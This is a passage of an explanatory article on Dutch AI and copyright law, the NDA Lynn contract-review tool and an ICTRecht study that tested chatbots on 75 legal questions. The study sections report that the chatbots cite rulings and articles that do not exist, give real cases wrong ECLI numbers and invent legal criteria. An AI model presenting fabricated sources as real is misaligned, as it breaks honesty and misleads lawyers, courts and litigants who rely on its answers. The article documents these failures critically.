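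But they didn't expect a good standard to save the system. Once opting out is easy, rightholders have no reason not to do it, and the exception effectively no longer applies. A plain ban would have had the same result with less confusion, they wrote. That result would also hurt small AI companies most, because the established ones have already collected their data and can pay for more.

They were right about the rush to opt out. BumaStemra's *My works appear in an AI training dataset* explains that the Dutch music rights organisation opted out for its whole repertoire in 2024 and now demands permission and payment for AI training. Dutch image makers got their own opt-out tool the same year, and an international version followed in November 2025, according to BBK's *The Federatie Beeldrechten Launches International Version of AI Opt Out Now!* (2025). Visser thought the legal force was unclear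 when similar organisations in France and the Netherlands announced a collective opt-out for their members. A crawler that finds song lyrics on a fan site also has no obvious way to detect such an announcement.

The comparison with a plain ban seems less convincing to me. Many online works have no active owner, or one who doesn't care. A ban would put these off limits, while the present system lets anyone with lawful access mine them. Visser notes that most online material carried no reservation when AI companies collected it, and that it probably can't be removed from their models. He wonders whether anyone would realistically make developers destroy those models and start over.

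### Does AI "learn"?

On 27 June 2025 Engelfriet complained on LinkedIn about people who write that AI "learns", "understands" or "thinks". He wrote that this was bad for the legal debate, because lawyers pick a metaphor and then build their legal positions on it. He described AI as "Excel on steroids" and wanted lawyers to begin with what the system really does.

Michiel Smit, a doctoral researcher in intellectual property at Leiden, replied in *De verboden metafoor* ("The forbidden metaphor"). He suspects that Engelfriet was reacting to a ruling from Northern California that training an AI model was fair use, the flexible American exception to copyright. The judge had compared the training to the way children learn. Smit agrees that a metaphor is no basis for a legal analysis and that the statutory terms decide. But he thinks it is impossible to avoid words for things humans do. People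 also train and regurgitate, and "generate" means the same as "create". Engelfriet and Visser themselves had written about "machine learning models" the year before.

Smit also finds the comparison useful. Humans can't learn to speak or write without examples either, and how few they need shows how inefficient current AI is. As for Excel, he points out that a spreadsheet is not a neural network and doesn't produce new texts or pictures with an element of chance.

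The word matters legally because of what may remain in the model after training. If a model picks up only general patterns, as a reader picks up a style, only the copies made during training need an exception. If it stores a recognisable work, the developer must also justify the copy inside the model. When Smit typed only the name "Hergé" into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, he got pictures of Tintin. He hadn't uploaded any, so in his view Tintin must be in the model. Storing him as numbers makes no difference, since a vinyl record is also a copy even though you need a record player to hear it. It also doesn't help the developer if the prompt produces a copy only one time in five.

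Here Smit himself drops the comparison with a human learner, because millions of strangers can't extract a comic book from the head of someone who knows it by heart. Engelfriet had argued that training differs from traditional copying, which people did deliberately to take some of the maker's market. Smit replies that a model that reproduces works can threaten their normal exploitation, and that infringement doesn't depend on intent. He acknowledges that Engelfriet had expressly left memorised works out of his post.

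The two are closer than their titles suggest, because Engelfriet's advice to start with what the system does leads to Smit's question of whether the work is still in the system. Engelfriet's comparison with a spreadsheet illustrates this better than the comparison with a child, since people know that Excel can store a complete text.

### Who owns the output, and who pays if it infringes?

Copyright protects a picture made with AI only if the picture shows enough human creativity. Visser reported in April 2024 that countries disagreed about what counts as enough. The US Copyright Office had refused several images despite extensive human instructions, while a Beijing court had protected one because of the user's prompts and selection. Visser found both positions defensible. He expected the EU to build on a 2011 ruling about portrait photographs, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a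 photographer can make creative choices before, during and after taking the picture. By analogy, detailed prompts and careful selection might be enough, but no European court had yet decided this.

Output can also infringe someone else's copyright. Microsoft and Google have promised to indemnify their users against such claims, but Visser warns against relying too much on this. A Dutch company that publishes an infringing picture faces the claim itself and must then try to recover the money from a supplier in the United States. If the picture looks too much like an existing work, he also expects a Dutch court to ask the company to prove that the picture wasn't derived from that work. This may be impossible if the company doesn't know what the model was trained on.

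### Personal data in prompts

ICTRecht tells ChatGPT users not to put personal information about themselves or anyone else in a prompt. It also tells them to double-check any personal information in the output and, if they have a paid account, to use the data settings to keep their conversations private. An HR employee who pastes application letters into ChatGPT breaks the first of these rules, even if she only wants a summary.

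## What did his own tests show about AI doing legal work?

Engelfriet wants lawyers to begin with what an AI system actually does, and he has twice tested how AI handles legal work. In 2017 he launched NDA Lynn, a program that checked confidentiality agreements. In 2025 he and eight colleagues at ICTRecht published a study in which they asked four popular chatbots 75 legal questions. AI was useful for sorting and drafting text, but the chatbots sometimes cited law that didn't exist.

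### NDA Lynn

Companies routinely sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), often without reading them closely, because a lawyer's review costs money. Engelfriet used to do such reviews himself. In The Next Web's *This AI checks NDAs for free* (2018), he explained that a businessman who can't afford a review of every NDA only needs to know which ones a professional should look at. He and Steven Ras, his fellow partner at ICTRecht, built the AI tool NDA Lynn to do this first check.

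Engelfriet started with 300 NDAs from his own archive, about 10,000 sentences, and labelled them by hand. He then trained the models with BigML, a cloud machine-learning service. He wrote a paper about the project, *Creating an Artificial Intelligence for NDA Evaluation*, and a shorter explanation for BigML's blog in April 2018. By then the collection had grown to more than 1,200 NDAs of 30 to 60 sentences each, he wrote in *Getting the NDA out of the Way with Machine Learning*.

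One model put each sentence of a new NDA into one of more than twenty categories, such as the agreement's purpose, its duration or security obligations. The program treated all sentences in a category as one clause. A separate model for that category then classified the clause as, for example, strict, relaxed or in between.

Finally, a simple table turned the result into a verdict, based on the one question users had to answer in advance: whether they were giving information, getting it or both. A relaxed security clause is bad for a company that hands over its customer list, because the list could end up with a competitor without anyone breaking the agreement. The company that receives the list has less reason to object.

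The labels reflected Engelfriet's own preferences as a lawyer, and he told The Next Web that a clause the program marked as a "dealbreaker" wasn't necessarily bad. The program also picked up a bias he didn't have. It kept rating even lenient NDAs under California law as too strict, because the original collection happened to contain many strict NDAs from California.

Published accuracy figures for NDA Lynn differ. In February 2018, Artificial Lawyer's *Dutch AI Start-Up, NDA Lynn, Seeks To Crack Everyday Doc Review* reported that the program identified 87.21% of clauses correctly. Its precision, the share of its positive identifications that were right, was 88.24%, and its recall, the share of real instances that it found, was 82.85%. A week later, The Next Web reported 94.8% accuracy in the latest tests. In April, Engelfriet reported 94% accuracy for sorting sentences and well over 90% on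 average for judging how strict a clause was.

None of these figures measures how often the final verdict was right. At 94%, an NDA of 30 to 60 sentences would have about two to four sentences in the wrong category. The Next Web compared NDA Lynn favourably with human lawyers, who had averaged 85% in a study by LawGeex, a competitor of NDA Lynn, but that was a different test. Engelfriet told Artificial Lawyer that NDA Lynn could wrongly flag a harmless clause but had never approved a clearly unusual one. Approving a bad clause is the worse mistake in a first check, but he gave no figures for how often each mistake happened.

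About 2,000 people had used the program by February 2018. It was free for anyone who let it learn from their document, and about 90% agreed. The others paid €45. For €99, Engelfriet reviewed the NDA himself. A later Business Edition let companies change the table to suit their own policy, for instance if they didn't mind an NDA that lasted forever.

ICTRecht now offers a free chatbot for the same task, though the firm doesn't present it as NDA Lynn's successor. According to ICTRecht's *Custom GPT's*, the chatbot is a version of ChatGPT with the firm's own instructions and legal knowledge. Building such a tool doesn't require anyone to label thousands of sentences. However, NDA Lynn could only choose from fixed categories, so while it could misjudge a clause, it couldn't make up a court ruling about it.

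### The 75 questions

In *Kun je AI vertrouwen voor juridisch werk?* ("Can you trust AI for legal work?"), Caspers, Engelfriet and colleagues (2025) tested the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions covered privacy, contracts, intellectual property, employment and company law, at three levels of difficulty. An easy question was whether someone who works an eight-hour day has a right to a break. A hard one was who has to report a data breach when an airline advertises through a social media platform.

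The team asked plain questions, without telling the chatbot to act as an experienced Dutch lawyer or asking it to clarify its answer, because they expected most lawyers to use chatbots this way. They put every question to the free versions twice in December 2024 and to the paid versions once in January 2025, for a total of 900 answers. Experienced lawyers graded the answers for accuracy, relevance and completeness.

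An answer gained a point for accuracy for each correct fact or reference that the question called for, and lost one for each incorrect fact or reference. Omissions did not lower the accuracy score.

Caspers and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when an employer may dismiss on the spot a sick employee who works as a freelancer during his sick leave. The chatbot named the correct article, which requires an urgent reason, and listed plausible factors such as the effect of the work on his recovery. It also cited a 2023 ruling of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Jansen/Retail BV*, which doesn't exist. The answer got one point for the article, one for the factors and minus one for the ruling, so its accuracy score was still positive. It got 6 out of 10 for relevance and 4 for completeness, mainly because it didn't mention the ban on dismissing employees during illness.

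This method is lenient on fabricated sources, since one correct article number makes up for a ruling that doesn't exist. The model answer is also doubtful, because the chatbot lost marks for leaving out the ban on dismissal during illness. Article 7:670a of the Dutch Civil Code lifts that ban when an employer dismisses someone on the spot for an urgent reason, though illness can still affect whether the reason is urgent enough. If other model answers contain similar mistakes, some of the grades are wrong too.

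### The scores

The paid versions got the following average grades for accuracy, out of ten.

| Area of law | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Contracts | 7.1 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Intellectual property | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Employment | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Company law | 8.2 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

Caspers and colleagues declare Claude the overall winner. It averaged 7.9 over the five areas and ChatGPT averaged 7.8, a difference too small to mean much after a single round of questions. They also call ChatGPT the best on contracts, with "a meagre 7.1", although their table gives Gemini 7.3. They advise against using Copilot for employment law at all.

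The free versions did much worse. Free ChatGPT scored zero on the easy questions about intellectual property, and the authors blame this on the large amount of American legal material on the internet.

The grades in the table don't help in choosing a chatbot today. The paid models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Office version of Copilot as it was in January 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since.

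### Is AI better at hard questions?

The chatbots did better on complex questions than on basic ones, which was the study's most surprising conclusion. In NJB's *AI faalt op juridische basiskennis, maar overtreft verwachtingen bij complexe vraagstukken*, a press release about the study, Engelfriet said the chatbots made a striking number of subtle mistakes on basic questions but excelled at structuring and exploring complex material. He contrasted this with many lawyers' expectation that AI is good at straightforward factual answers.

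The averages seem to support him at first. Paid ChatGPT averaged 7.6 on the easy questions and 8.0 on the hard ones, and Claude averaged 7.8 and 7.9. Copilot also did slightly better on the hard questions, but Gemini dropped from 7.3 to 6.7.

However, the improvement comes entirely from intellectual property, where ChatGPT scored 5.0 on the easy questions and 9.1 on the hard ones. Without that field, all four paid versions did better on the easy questions. ChatGPT then scores 8.2 on the easy questions and 7.8 on the hard ones, and Claude scores 8.5 and 7.5. Caspers and colleagues explain that the harder intellectual property questions left more room for digressions and general explanation, which still earned points. Under their rules, correct information that nobody asked for should have earned nothing.

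The hard questions were also often a different kind of task. The chatbots had to draft clauses in contract law, such as a liability clause for a software supplier, and documents in company law, such as shareholder resolutions. According to the paper, this largely explains the better results on hard company law questions, and chatbots seem better at imitating legal language than at getting the law right. The hard employment law questions were about complicated situations at work, and all four paid versions did worse on them than on the easy ones, with Claude's score falling from 8.1 to 5.2.

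The study shows that chatbots could draft a decent text, but it doesn't show that they were better at hard legal problems than at easy ones.

The conclusion that the chatbots knew European law better than Dutch law has more support. The paid versions averaged 8.2 in privacy law, which is largely European, and only about 6 in employment law. Caspers and colleagues suspect that the models learned from more text about law that EU countries share. But company law, which is mostly national, was ChatGPT's best area and Claude's second best.

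The study omits a comparison with human lawyers by design, so it doesn't show whether Claude's 6.5 in employment law is worse than what a company lawyer who rarely deals with dismissals would get.

### Fabricated sources

All four chatbots sometimes cited rulings or articles that didn't exist. The paid versions did so less often, but Caspers and colleagues don't give a percentage. They consider blind trust in the chatbots' legal knowledge the greatest risk. ChatGPT and Claude also regularly gave a real case the wrong ECLI number, the code that identifies a European court ruling. Sometimes a chatbot combined parts of several rulings into a rule with no basis in any of them.

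Mark Zijlstra, ICTRecht's head of legal technology and a co-author, said in the NJB press release that a fake ruling still stands out, but an invented list of legal criteria is much harder to recognise. Some mistakes have no source to check. One chatbot wrote that a contract counts as never having existed after *ontbinding* (ending it because the other side didn't perform). That is the effect of *vernietiging* (annulment), and even the paid versions kept confusing the two.

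When the study came out in February 2025, there were no Dutch rulings yet on professional liability or discipline over lawyers' use of AI. The study cited a New York case in which a judge had found it careless of a lawyer to rely on case law that ChatGPT had made up. According to the study, this reasoning would fit Dutch law perfectly.

The disciplinary board in 's-Hertogenbosch reprimanded a lawyer who had used AI in two tenancy cases in 2025 (Monterie, 2026, *Advocate berispt na juridisch geknoei met ai*). She had no experience in tenancy law, thought of AI as a kind of search engine, and neither checked the references nor read the rulings. She also failed to appear at the hearings. The board took into account that AI literacy was not yet common at the time, although the AI Act's literacy duty had already applied for some months.

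According to the law firm FLIB, another Dutch lawyer got off lightly because the court thought the nonsense quotations had not affected the outcome. FLIB thinks losing the case because of them would have been obvious professional misconduct.

People without a lawyer run a similar risk. In 2026, HAN University of Applied Sciences had ten people without a lawyer use ChatGPT in a consumer dispute. They produced usable complaint letters, but HAN's *Casus consumentenrecht* reports that the best of their five summonses met only 6 of the 14 legal requirements. A court can declare such a summons void. HAN also mentions a 2025 ruling in which the Oost-Brabant district court awarded full legal costs because of AI errors. Dutch courts normally award only a standard amount.

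These cases show that fabricated sources continued to reach Dutch courts after the study came out. They aren't a reliable measure of how good the latest models are, because they also depend on what people asked and whether they checked the answer.

Judges have also had to decide how much weight to give a chatbot's answer as evidence. In June 2024 a judge in Nijmegen based an award of damages partly on information from ChatGPT. According to Advocatie, the dispute was about a roof extension that shaded a neighbour's solar panels. VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026) reports a more recent ruling, in which a Dutch judge disregarded a ChatGPT analysis of a business plan. The lawyer hadn't supplied the prompt or explained the "temperature", a setting that makes the output more or less random, and admitted that ChatGPT had seen only an incomplete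 draft. ICTRecht's *Richtlijnen gebruik ChatGPT* had already advised users not to delete their conversations, in case they needed them as evidence.

### Advice to lawyers

Caspers and colleagues tell lawyers to check every source a chatbot cites, starting with whether it exists. They expressly reject checking only a sample. ICTRecht is inconsistent about this. The closing tips in its factsheet on custom GPTs recommend both verifying all references and checking them by sample. The stricter advice is better, because one fabricated ruling is enough to get a lawyer into trouble.

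But checking sources doesn't reveal what a chatbot has left out, and a lawyer who is new to a field may not notice. The authors therefore suggest using AI to find the right questions. For example, a company lawyer could ask which legal concepts are relevant to a reorganisation, then look them up in official sources or go to a specialist. The lawyer in the tenancy cases also used AI in a field she didn't know, but she skipped the second step.

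All this takes time that clients may not want to pay for. Many now bring their lawyer a document written by AI, and Mr. Online's *Cliënten weten het vaker beter met AI* (2026) reports that the errors in it create extra work. The paid chatbots in the study cost about €20 a month, which may also be a poor guide to what firms will pay in future. Kroese's *Advocaten klem tussen stijgende AI-kosten en cliënten die minder willen betalen* (2026) reports that suppliers of legal AI are changing their prices because their costs are rising steeply, while clients expect advice to get cheaper. Three experts in the article, including Zijlstra, expect trouble for firms that keep billing by the hour.

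Caspers and colleagues point out that the company behind a chatbot is a third party, so removing names from a document is not enough to keep it confidential if it still contains trade secrets. They say that using a free version for real cases is close to professional negligence, because the answers are poor and the provider has wide rights to use what people type in. They think a ban on AI wouldn't help, because staff would use free tools in secret.

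Their advice on Gemini is odd, though. They call the paid version acceptable for smaller firms, but also report that Google's terms prohibited entering confidential information even in that version.

The authors knew that the Dutch Bar was working on its own rules. The Nederlandse orde van advocaten (2025) published similar guidance that December, telling lawyers to share only what is strictly necessary and not to put confidential client documents into a tool like ChatGPT without safeguards such as a solid contract.

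ICTRecht's lawyers use the business version of ChatGPT, which doesn't train on their input. The firm chose it over Copilot partly because of the 2025 study, and has promised to repeat the study with newer models. ICTRecht's *Hoe wij ChatGPT gebruiken* forbids staff to enter sensitive personal data into AI systems that aren't designed for it, or to give ChatGPT client data covered by specific confidentiality agreements. A lawyer must check every output before anyone uses or shares it, and the final interpretation and wording must be the lawyer's own.

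ICTRecht says these limits keep the risks low enough that it doesn't need a full data protection impact assessment. The Nederlandse orde van advocaten describes that assessment as mandatory when AI processes personal data. ICTRecht's reading is closer to the GDPR's risk-based test, but its conclusion that the risks are low depends on staff following the rules. The firm says it can't see how individual employees use its custom GPTs.

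Caspers and colleagues think that AI makes a lawyer's duty of care heavier, because its answers sound convincing even when they are wrong. They write that a lawyer cannot use "the AI said so" as a defence, just as a lawyer cannot blame a trainee whose sources nobody had checked.
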